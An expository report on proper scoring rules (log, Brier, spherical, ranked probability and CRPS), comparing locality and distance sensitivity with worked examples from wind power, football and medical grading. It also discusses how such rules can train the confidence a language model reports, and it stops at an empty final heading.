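# Local and distance-sensitive scoring rules as training signals for the probabilities a model reports

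## Scoring rules and the places where a model's probability can be read

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number that grades the forecast. For example, it can grade a forecast of a 70% chance of rain on a day when it rained. A forecaster's average score over many days measures their skill. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology in the 1950s, and it later spread to economics, psychology and machine learning. People use the same formulas to compare finished forecasts and to train statistical models, which learn by minimising the score.

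The second use has recently reached large language models. A model can attach a probability to its answer, but that probability is often too high. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained only to give correct answers as systematically overconfident. Other software often uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept, so it accepts wrong answers that come with high confidence. Training on a scoring rule is a natural remedy, but different rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently. Some rules depend only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, while others depend on the whole forecast, and a few of those give credit for probability placed near that outcome. The practical question is whether the choice of rule changes what a trained model reports, and whether any rule pushes it to report something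 other than its own probabilities.

A model's credence is the probability it assigns to a claim or an outcome, however that probability is read from the model. Its report is the number that the scoring rule grades, which can differ from its credence.

### Why propriety matters

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about that gap in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He observed that a forecaster who knows the scoring system may find it easier to study the system than the weather, and may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier used "hedging" for any adjustment of a forecast made to improve its score, as the forecasting literature still does. From here on, this report uses the word only for reporting probabilities that are more spread out or more central than one's credences to score better.

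A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define both terms for rewards, which a forecaster wants to maximise. Most recent work uses losses, where lower is better, and only the sign changes.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The proof that it is strictly proper takes one line. Let p be the credence and r the report. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − r)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the loss is r². The expected loss is therefore

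p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the loss that comes from the event being uncertain. It does not contain r, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is a square, and it is zero only when r = p. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) derives the same decomposition for any number of outcomes.

Absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, rewards exaggerated reports over honest ones. If a model's credence is 0.8 and it reports r, its expected absolute error is 0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r, or 0.8 − 0.6r, which falls as r rises. The best report is therefore 1, with an expected loss of 0.20 against 0.32 for the honest 0.8. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.16 to 0.20. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that the best report under absolute error is always 0 or 1, depending on which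 side of one half the credence lies.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by sampling, with probability r of answering yes, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is r when the truth is yes and 1 − r when the truth is no, which in both cases is one minus the absolute error of r. Training on that reward pushes r towards 0 or 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident, because the objective is accuracy and not a proper score.

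The zero-one loss shows why strictness also matters. It is 0 when the outcome given the higher probability occurs, and 1 otherwise. This loss is proper because no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. But a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 has the same expected loss when reporting 0.51 or 0.99, so the loss gives the forecaster no incentive to report 0.8 exactly.

### Four scores and five outcomes

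Write a forecast over several outcomes as a list of probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, and let outcome j be the one that occurs. Let oᵢ be 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. As losses, the four scores that matter most for what follows are:

- Log score: −ln fⱼ, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. This is the usual cross-entropy loss of machine learning.
- Brier score: Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)², the squared difference between forecast and outcome, summed over outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event it is common to take the square only once, as above, which halves the number.
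- Spherical score: 1 − fⱼ / √(Σᵢ fᵢ²), one minus the outcome's probability divided by the length of the forecast, treated as a vector.
- Ranked probability score (RPS): Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², where Fₖ is the sum of the first k forecast probabilities and Oₖ is the sum of the first k values of o. It needs outcomes that come in an order; for numerical outcomes an integral replaces the sum, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

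All four are strictly proper. To see how they differ, suppose a wind farm's output will fall into one of five intervals, ordered from lowest to highest, and the third occurs. This example and forecasts A and B in the table come from *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022); forecast C is added here. All three forecasts give the third interval a probability of 0.6 and differ only in how the remaining 0.4 is distributed.

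| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| B = (0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | 0.511 | 0.24 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| C = (0, 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.511 | 0.32 | 0.168 | 0.16 |

The log loss is the same for all three because it depends only on the 0.6, the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Scores with this property are called local, and with three or more outcomes the log score is essentially the only proper score that has it.

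The Brier and spherical scores are non-local, so they depend on the whole forecast. Both are worse for C, which puts the remaining 0.4 on one wrong interval, than for A and B, which split it equally between two. In the Brier score, the split adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while the single interval adds 0.4² = 0.16. Neither score depends on which wrong intervals receive the probability, so A and B tie even though A's misplaced probability is next to the true interval and B's is as far from it as possible.

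RPS gives A and B different scores. The cumulative forecast for A is (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1) and the cumulative outcome is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). These differ by 0.2 at two steps, so the loss for A is 0.08. The forecast for B is off by 0.2 at four steps, so its loss is 0.16. A scoring rule is distance-sensitive if it gives a better score when the remaining probability lies on outcomes closer to the one that occurred.

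Forecast C shows a limit of this definition. All of C's misplaced probability is adjacent to the outcome, as in A, yet C's RPS is as bad as B's, because C misses by 0.4 at a single step and RPS squares each miss. The formal definition that Raja and colleagues use avoids this problem by comparing only some pairs of forecasts. It requires a forecast to score worse than another if it moves probability away from the outcome on either side and moves none closer. B must therefore score worse than A, but the definition does not rank B against C, because B puts probability further out but has less of it below the outcome. So RPS is distance-sensitive, but its value also depends on whether the errors fall on one side of the outcome or both.

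A non-local score need not be distance-sensitive, as the Brier column shows. People often call any non-local score distance-sensitive anyway, according to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a page of documentation for forecasting software. Another forecast from Raja and colleagues, (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), spreads the remaining probability evenly. Its Brier score of 0.20 is better than A's 0.24, but its RPS of 0.10 is worse than A's 0.08. The two scores rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, although both are non-local and strictly proper.

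Every strictly proper score gives its best expected value when a forecaster reports the right probabilities, so the differences between these scores matter only for imperfect forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A model in training is an imperfect forecaster, so the choice of score could matter a good deal.

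### Two outcomes

Most of the distinctions above disappear when there are only two outcomes. A forecast that gives "yes" a probability of r must give "no" a probability of 1 − r, so the remaining probability can't be distributed in different ways. There is also only one wrong outcome, so no wrong outcome is nearer than another. Every binary score depends only on r and on what happened, so it is trivially local.

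With two possible outcomes, the ranked probability score (RPS) reduces to the binary Brier score. Its sum has two terms, and the last is always zero because the cumulative totals for the forecast and the outcome have both reached 1. The remaining term is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is the outcome.

In most experiments on stated confidence, a model answers a question and then gives the probability that its answer is right. The question may have thousands of possible answers, but the model is scored on a probability over only two outcomes, right and wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) set up the problem this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, with one function of the confidence for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. They also survey earlier work that used log and Brier rewards. Such experiments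 can compare the shapes of scores, but they can't test whether locality or sensitivity to distance makes a difference, because neither varies.

If a model reports 0.9 for an answer that turns out to be wrong, the log loss is 2.30, the binary Brier loss is 0.81 and the spherical loss is 0.89. At a report of 0.99, the log loss doubles to 4.61, while the Brier loss rises only to 0.98 and the spherical loss to 0.99. As the report approaches certainty, the log loss grows without limit, while the other two approach 1.

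### Where the credence comes from

To score a language model's probability, we usually read it from one of three places, and the choice affects how training can work.

The most direct place to read a model's probability is in its token probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the question is multiple choice, the probabilities of the option letters are already a forecast. This works badly for free text because, as Fan and colleagues point out, the probability of a passage reflects how likely that wording is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. Their method, CREDO, avoids this problem by reserving two tokens for expressing credence. After the model has answered, CREDO compares the probabilities of the two tokens at a fixed position and takes one token's share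 of their combined probability as the credence.

Token probabilities are convenient for training because they vary smoothly with the model's parameters. A developer who has the right answer can use any of the four scores as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss and adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it. Reinforcement learning, where the model tries something and receives a reward, is also possible, and it becomes necessary when the developer sees only the result of the model's choice. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message routed to one department, where the result shows whether that department was right but not which other one would have been. The paper argues that when the right answer is available, using the score directly as a loss reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling.

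The second place is a number the model writes in ordinary text after its answer, such as "0.8" or "80%". Much of its appeal is that anyone can read it without access to the model's internals. But the model samples this number, and sampling can't be differentiated, so a score on the number can enter training only as a reward, as Fan and colleagues explain. Variation in the sampled number also raises the expected Brier loss. A model that writes 0.7 half the time and 0.9 half the time has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always writes 0.8, whatever the outcome.

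Developers can also train a model's stated probabilities by imitation, using example responses that end with a better number. The ordinary cross-entropy loss scores that number's digits as text. If the target is 0.8, the loss depends only on the model's probability of writing 0.8, regardless of whether it would otherwise have written 0.7 or 0.1. The loss is therefore local over the possible numerals and ignores their order.

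The usual way to train on a reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses, and each receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a question and states confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the rewards are −0.81, −0.81, −0.64 and −0.09. After the adjustment they are about −0.75, −0.75, −0.18 and +1.68, so the model becomes more likely to write 0.3 in such cases. If it had stated 0.9 all four times, the rewards would have been equal and the adjusted values zero, so the model would have learned nothing from these answers.

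For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the confidences for wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as those for right answers. They also prove that the less likely the model is to sample a particular number, the weaker the training pressure on that number. A model that almost never writes the honest number may therefore not learn to report it, even though a strictly proper reward makes that number optimal.

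The third place is the spread of repeated samples. If the model is asked the same question 20 times and 14 responses give the same answer, its credence in that answer is 0.7. Free-text responses first have to be grouped by meaning. Training here also works through rewards. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that uses the group of responses GRPO already samples. In addition to correctness, it rewards agreement among the correct responses and disagreement among the incorrect ones, so that the model's answers vary less when it is right than when it is wrong.

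The three readings can differ. The same paper found that responses giving the same answer to a question had different stated confidences. Evidence that a scoring rule improves one reading is therefore weak evidence that it improves the others.

### Calibration and its usual measure

The goal of most of these experiments is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are right.

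The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

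Wang and colleagues note that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Brier's original article provides an example with ten forecasts of rain, on occasions when it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions, with a Brier score (summed over both outcomes; lower is better) of 0.42, but the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Wang and colleagues therefore report the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

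## Why the log score is the only local proper score, and what that costs

In the wind-farm example, the log score gave forecasts A, B and C the same loss because all three put 0.6 on the interval that occurred. The other three scores in the table could not have had this property in general and remained proper. With three or more possible outcomes, any smooth proper score that depends only on which outcome occurred and on the probability given to it must have the form

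S(j, f) = aⱼ − λ ln fⱼ, with λ > 0.

The constant λ sets the scale, and aⱼ may differ between outcomes but does not depend on the forecast. Neither affects which report scores best, so in practice the log score is the only rule the theorem allows. Statisticians usually cite *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) for this result, but *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits Shuford and colleagues with a proof in 1966.

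### The proof

The proof uses the condition that any best report must satisfy. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) applies the same condition to a wider class of scores. Suppose a forecaster has credences p₁, p₂ and so on, reports probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, and receives loss sⱼ(fⱼ) when outcome j occurs. The expected loss is Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ(fᵢ), and the forecaster can choose any reported probabilities that sum to 1.

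At the best report, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another can't lower the expected loss. The marginal effect pᵢsᵢ′(fᵢ) must therefore be the same for every outcome. If the score is proper, the best report is p itself, so

p₁s₁′(p₁) = p₂s₂′(p₂) = p₃s₃′(p₃) = …

must hold whatever the credences are.

If we now hold p₁ fixed and move probability between outcomes 2 and 3, the first term stays the same, so p₂s₂′(p₂) must stay the same too, even though p₂ has changed. The product is therefore a constant, −λ. So s₂′(p₂) = −λ/p₂, which means s₂(p₂) must be −λ ln p₂ plus a constant. The same argument works for every other outcome.

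With two outcomes, the argument fails because fixing p₁ also fixes p₂. The only remaining requirement is that ps₁′(p) equal (1 − p)s₂′(1 − p), which many functions satisfy. The binary Brier score does, because s(p) = (1 − p)² gives ps′(p) = −2p(1 − p), which stays the same when p and 1 − p are swapped.

The theorem implies that the Brier score stops being proper if a developer training a model on multiple-choice questions keeps only the term for the correct option, (1 − fⱼ)². Suppose the model's credences over three options are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Reporting them gives an expected loss of 0.400, but reporting (0.613, 0.355, 0.032) gives 0.387. The shortened score thus pushes the model to exaggerate its two likelier options and report almost no probability for the third.

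### Weaker kinds of locality

Other proper scores become available if the score may also depend on the forecast very close to the outcome. For a numerical quantity, the forecast is a density q, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, study scores that use the density at the outcome x together with its first two derivatives there. The best-known example is Hyvärinen's score, which as a loss is

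((ln q)′(x))² + 2(ln q)″(x).

The Hyvärinen score depends on the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals (x − μ)²/σ⁴ − 2/σ². *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) shows that proper scores based on derivatives of the density at the outcome exist if and only if the highest derivative is of even order.

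Hyvärinen's score is useful when a forecast is hard to normalise. Many statistical models produce a curve h(x) with the right shape but an unknown total area Z, so that q is h/Z. The log score requires Z, which may take a lot of computation to find. Hyvärinen's score doesn't, because it uses only the slope and curvature of ln q. Since ln q = ln h − ln Z and ln Z is constant, these are the same as the slope and curvature of ln h. The higher-order scores don't require Z either, unless they include a multiple of the log score.

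A forecast over discrete outcomes has no derivatives, so Dawid and colleagues assign each outcome a set of neighbours and let the score depend on the probabilities of the outcome and its neighbours. If the outcomes are whole numbers and each number's neighbours are the numbers just before and after it, a score can use ratios such as fₓ₊₁/fₓ. Any common factor cancels in a ratio, so here too the forecast doesn't have to sum to 1. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every smooth proper score that is local in this sense is a multiple of the log score plus a part that can be computed without normalising the forecast.

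A method for counting the fish in a lake illustrates the benefit. Someone repeatedly catches a fish at random, tags it and returns it. Fish that are never caught leave no record, so the probabilities of the observed counts need renormalising, and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate has no explicit formula. A score based on ratios gives an explicit estimate of the average number of catches per fish in the lake. The estimate is the total number of catches minus the number of fish caught exactly once, all divided by the number of different fish caught. With 100 catches and 80 different fish, 65 of them caught only once, the estimate is 35/80, or about 0.44, which implies about 229 fish in the lake.

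Because Hyvärinen's score ignores a density's overall scale, it can give the same score to very different forecasts. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example in which a density has one hump above zero and a mirror-image hump below, with weights α and 1 − α, and falls to zero between them. At any positive outcome, changing α only multiplies the density by a constant, which doesn't affect the score. A forecast that gives positive values a probability of 99% therefore gets the same score as one that gives them 1%. Ehm and Gneiting exclude such densities by requiring the density to be positive everywhere, but forecasts with different weights would still be hard to distinguish by this score if the density between the humps were positive but very small. A language model already normalises its token probabilities, so there is little reason to train it with a score that has this weakness.

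### The case for locality

A forecaster's log losses over a series of questions add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. That product is its likelihood, the probability it gave to everything that happened. Suppose two models start with equal odds of being the better one, and on each of three questions the first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3. The first model's total loss is lower by 3 ln 2, and Bayes' rule makes the odds 8 to 1 in its favour. Bickel notes that the log score is the only score consistent with weighting forecasters by Bayes' rule.

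The log score also has a natural unit, the bit, when logarithms are taken to base 2. An outcome given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one given 1/8 has a loss of three. An efficient code built from the forecast would need about that many binary digits to record the outcome. The expected log loss of an honest forecast is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and the extra expected loss from a wrong forecast is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

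For language models, locality also saves computation. The log loss of a passage is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so training needs only the probabilities of the tokens that occur. A Brier score over whole passages would require summing the squared probabilities of all the passages the model could have written.

Locality can also be defended on principle. Bernardo, whom Ehm and Gneiting quote, held that an assessment of a scientist's conclusions should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". On this view, it doesn't matter how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among outcomes that did not happen.

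Non-local scores can produce results that look unfair. Suppose the first of four options is correct. One student answers (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and another answers (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The first student gave the correct option more probability and has the lower log loss, 0.693 against 0.916. But the second student has the lower Brier loss, 0.48 against 0.50, and the lower spherical loss, 0.244 against 0.293. Bickel expects students to object to such results, though how much this matters depends on the setting.

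In practice, the Brier and log scores usually rank people similarly. Bickel analysed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four options per question. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on single questions and was 0.991 for total exam scores. Agreement was weaker in an earlier experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast stock prices over five outcomes and the correlation ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across ten sessions. The Stanford students knew they would be graded with the log score, so they had a strong reason to avoid very small probabilities, where the scores differ most.

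### Small probabilities and Selten's objection

The log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a true answer a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8, about the same as its total loss on 131 true answers given 0.9 each. One question can therefore decide a comparison between two models, and a single probability of zero on a true answer makes the average loss infinite. Developers often avoid this by clipping, which replaces very small probabilities with a minimum value, but clipping can make the score improper.

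In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) regards this sensitivity to small probabilities as a reason to reject the log score. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of zero and another, nearly identical theory gives it 0.001. If the second theory is true, using the first adds an infinite amount to the expected log loss. If the first is true, using the second adds only about 0.001. Under the Brier score, either mistake adds 0.000002.

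Selten shows that four axioms are enough to single out the Brier score, up to scale and an added constant:

- The order of the outcomes makes no difference.
- Adding an outcome with zero probability makes no difference.
- Honest reporting gives the best expected score.
- The expected loss from using forecast f when p is true equals the expected loss from using p when f is true, counting only the loss beyond what the true forecast would incur.

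The log and spherical scores satisfy the first three axioms but not the last, neutrality. Selten justifies neutrality by arguing that when two theories disagree and nobody yet knows which is right, the score should not penalize one possible error more than the other.

A defender of the log score can reply that giving zero probability to an event that happens is a worse error than giving 0.001 to an impossible one. A forecaster who calls an event impossible has ruled out ever learning otherwise, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. If the event then happens, it refutes the forecast completely, and the worst possible score seems fair. A forecaster who gives 0.001 to something impossible makes a much smaller claim, which no single observation could refute. This reply is convincing for a probability of exactly zero, but it doesn't settle how heavily a score should penalise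 probabilities that are merely too small.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01 and a model reports 0.0001. The expected log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.092, while the binary Brier loss rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Which score is better depends more on the data than on any axiom. If the event is a rare accident, the log score penalizes a hundredfold error that the Brier score barely penalizes. But if the event is a mistake in the answer key, the log score strongly pushes the model to fit noise.

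Neutrality narrows the choice of score even for a yes-or-no event, where locality rules nothing out. According to Bickel, Savage showed in 1971 that the Brier score is the only proper score with a symmetric loss for such an event. Someone who accepts neutrality therefore has a reason to prefer the Brier score even when a model reports only the probability that its answer is right. Philosophers have also derived the Brier score from other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two derivations from 2010, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and one by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia.

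### What else the Brier and spherical scores measure

Expanding the squares in the Brier score gives

1 − 2fⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢ².

The score depends only on fⱼ, the probability of the actual outcome, and the sum of squared probabilities, which measures how concentrated the forecast is. The sum is 1 when all the probability is on one outcome and falls to 1/n when it is spread evenly over n outcomes. The spherical score uses the same sum, but divides fⱼ by the square root of the sum.

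The sum is the same whichever outcome occurs, and it penalizes concentrated forecasts. In the exam example, the penalty was 0.50 for the first student, who split all the probability between two options, and 0.28 for the second. Without the penalty, the loss would be 1 − 2fⱼ, and the best report would put all the probability on the most likely outcome. The Brier score therefore needs this term to be proper, which weakens the complaint that it grades people on events that did not happen.

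With the fee included, a report that differs from the credences raises the expected Brier loss by the squared distance between them, as in the yes-or-no case. The expected spherical loss depends on the angle between the report and the credences as vectors, and is smallest when they point the same way. Friedman argued around 1980 that reports closer to the credences should always have a better expected score. Friedman proved that the Brier and spherical scores meet this requirement for suitable measures of distance, and conjectured that the log score does not meet it for any. Nau replied in 1985 that the requirement adds little beyond an ordering of forecasts that is itself hard to justify.

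### Which score best predicts correct decisions

Scores can be chosen by testing them on data as well as by axioms. Douven and Marjieh (2026, *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*) used a large dataset of probability judgments to compare the Brier, log and spherical scores, absolute error, and a family of power rules, which replace the Brier score's exponent of 2 with other values. They turned each probability into a plain judgment by counting a person as believing a claim if their probability for it was above a threshold, such as 0.8. They then tested which score best predicted whether these judgments were correct.

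The spherical score was the best predictor at lower thresholds, and the power rule with exponent 3 was best at higher ones. The Brier and log scores were rarely best. Much of each score's predictive power came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1), but these two qualities did not explain all of it for the Brier and spherical scores.

The best score might vary with the threshold because proper scores weight thresholds differently. For a yes-or-no event, a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from decisions at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.99. The spherical score gives almost three times as much weight to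 a threshold of one half as to thresholds near 0 or 1. If "lower thresholds" means those just above one half, these weights would help explain the spherical score's success there. But the same reasoning would favour the log score at very high thresholds, where it rarely won, so the weights are at best part of the explanation.

Douven and Marjieh's result is about using scores to measure existing judgments. A model trained on the spherical score would not necessarily make better decisions at low thresholds, because training also changes the probabilities. Some language models also make decisions that don't match any single probability. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, models made yes-or-no decisions at a series of thresholds. A consistent model switches from yes to no at most once as the threshold rises. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning was consistent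 every time. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning was consistent 71% of the time when it was given no features of the case, and only 45% of the time when it was given five.

Douven had already argued in *Scoring in Context* that the best score depends on the situation, because some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. None of the scores compared here takes those differences into account.

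## Whether a near miss deserves credit

Suppose one forecaster is certain that tomorrow's high will be 19 degrees, another is certain it will be 5, and it turns out to be 20. With one category per degree, both get a Brier loss of 2, the worst possible. The ranked probability score (RPS), where lower is better, is 1 for the first forecaster and 15 for the second. The dispute over RPS and its continuous version, CRPS, is about whether probability placed near the truth should improve a forecast's score.

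### A score for every threshold

RPS breaks a forecast over ordered outcomes into a series of yes-or-no questions. For a football match, with the outcomes ordered as home win, draw and away win, the questions are whether the home team won and whether it at least drew. The cumulative probability Fₖ is the forecast probability of a yes to question k, and RPS is the sum of the binary Brier losses on these probabilities. If the home team wins, a forecast of (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) loses 0.4² = 0.16 on the first question and 0.15² = 0.0225 on the second, for a total of 0.1825. Distance matters because probability placed on an outcome far from the actual one adds to the error on more questions than probability placed on a nearby one.

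Strict propriety follows from the binary case. Let Pₖ be the forecaster's own cumulative credence at threshold k. Applying the decomposition of the binary Brier score at each threshold gives an expected RPS of

Σₖ (Fₖ − Pₖ)² + Σₖ Pₖ(1 − Pₖ).

The second sum does not depend on the report. The first is zero only if Fₖ = Pₖ at every threshold. Each outcome's probability is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative totals, so a forecast that matches all the totals matches all the probabilities. The honest report is therefore the only best one. The thresholds need not count equally. A developer who cares most about one can multiply its loss by ten, and the score stays strictly proper.

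CRPS replaces the sum with an integral over every possible threshold x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to values up to x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. If G is the forecaster's own cumulative distribution, reporting F instead raises the expected loss by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is zero only when F and G are equal. Waghmare and Ziegel state this result for all distributions with a finite mean. Swapping F and G leaves the extra loss unchanged, so CRPS has the neutrality that Selten required of a score. RPS is neutral too, but it breaks Selten's first axiom because the order of the outcomes affects the score.

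### Distance minus spread

CRPS has a second form that is often easier to interpret:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and it rewards probability placed near the truth. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so it rewards spread. If a forecast puts everything on one value, the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error.

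The first term alone would not be proper, because its expected value is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on the median. For a yes-or-no event, this term is the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The second term corrects this exactly by subtracting half the average distance between draws. Subtracting the whole distance would overcorrect, and a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 would do best to report 0.65.

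RPS follows the same formula when neighbouring outcomes are one step apart. This explains why forecast C's loss was twice A's in the wind-farm example, even though both put 0.4 on intervals next to the true one. Both have an average distance of 0.4 from the outcome, but A's misplaced probability is split between the two sides. Two draws from A are therefore further apart on average, so its deduction is 0.32, compared with 0.24 for C.

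### Weather, football and medical grades

The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced RPS in 1969 for forecasts of ranked categories. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) reports that Murphy compared it with the Brier score a year later and recommended using it at least alongside the Brier score when outcomes have an order. Crediting near misses makes sense in weather forecasting because someone who prepares for light rain is better off in moderate rain than someone who prepares for a dry day. CRPS is now the most popular score in meteorology for numerical quantities. This is partly because weather services produce sets of simulations, and CRPS can work from those without a formula for the density (Bolin and Wallin, 2019, *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*).

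Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that football forecasts should get credit for a near miss. If the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal for a draw and two for a win, so a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. They described five imaginary matches with two forecasts each, and argued that one forecast in each pair was plainly better. Of the scores they tried, only the ranked probability score (RPS) ranked that forecast higher in all five matches. The log and Brier scores also do so in the first two. The other three matches are below, with the forecast they preferred first in each pair.

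| Result | Forecast (home, draw, away) | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 1.204 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| Draw | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 1.204 | 0.860 | 0.370 |
| Home win | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.511 | 0.245 | 0.183 |
| Home win | (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.511 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| Home win | (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) | 0.562 | 0.304 | 0.195 |
| Home win | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.200 |

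The last pair is the contentious one, because RPS gives the better score to the forecast with less probability on the actual result. Constantinou and Fenton defended this using the example of a bet against an away win. The better-scoring forecast gave that bet a 90% chance of winning, the other forecast gave it 80%, and the bet won.

Doctors who grade the severity of a disease also use ordered categories. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, argued for RPS on the ground that mistaking a healthy patient for a severely ill one is worse than being one grade out. Galdran trained a neural network on heart scans with three grades of valve disease and on retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease, then used each score to rank the network's test predictions from worst to best. If a score identifies bad predictions well, discarding the ones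 ranked worst should quickly improve the accuracy of the rest. Galdran measured this with an index of agreement that penalises a wrong grade by the square of its distance from the right one. Over the whole sequence of discards, RPS reached 14.76 on the heart scans, against 13.56 for the log score and 13.46 for the Brier score (higher is better). On the retinal images the figures were 17.81, 17.44 and 17.36.

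The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index itself penalises distant errors more than near ones. It shows that RPS is good at finding predictions that are far off, which is useful to people who already care about distance but doesn't give anyone else a reason to care about it.

Galdran also objected that RPS can give a larger loss to the forecast that is more confident in the correct grade. When the middle of three grades is correct, for example, (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) has a loss of 0.18 and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) has a loss of 0.205. Galdran's alternative adds up the absolute differences instead of the squared ones, then squares the total. But the sum of absolute differences is the average distance from the correct grade, without the deduction for spread, and the new score is improper. If all three grades are equally likely, then, leaving out a constant factor, an honest report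 has an expected loss of 0.81, while reporting certainty in the middle grade has an expected loss of only 0.67.

### Finding the better forecaster

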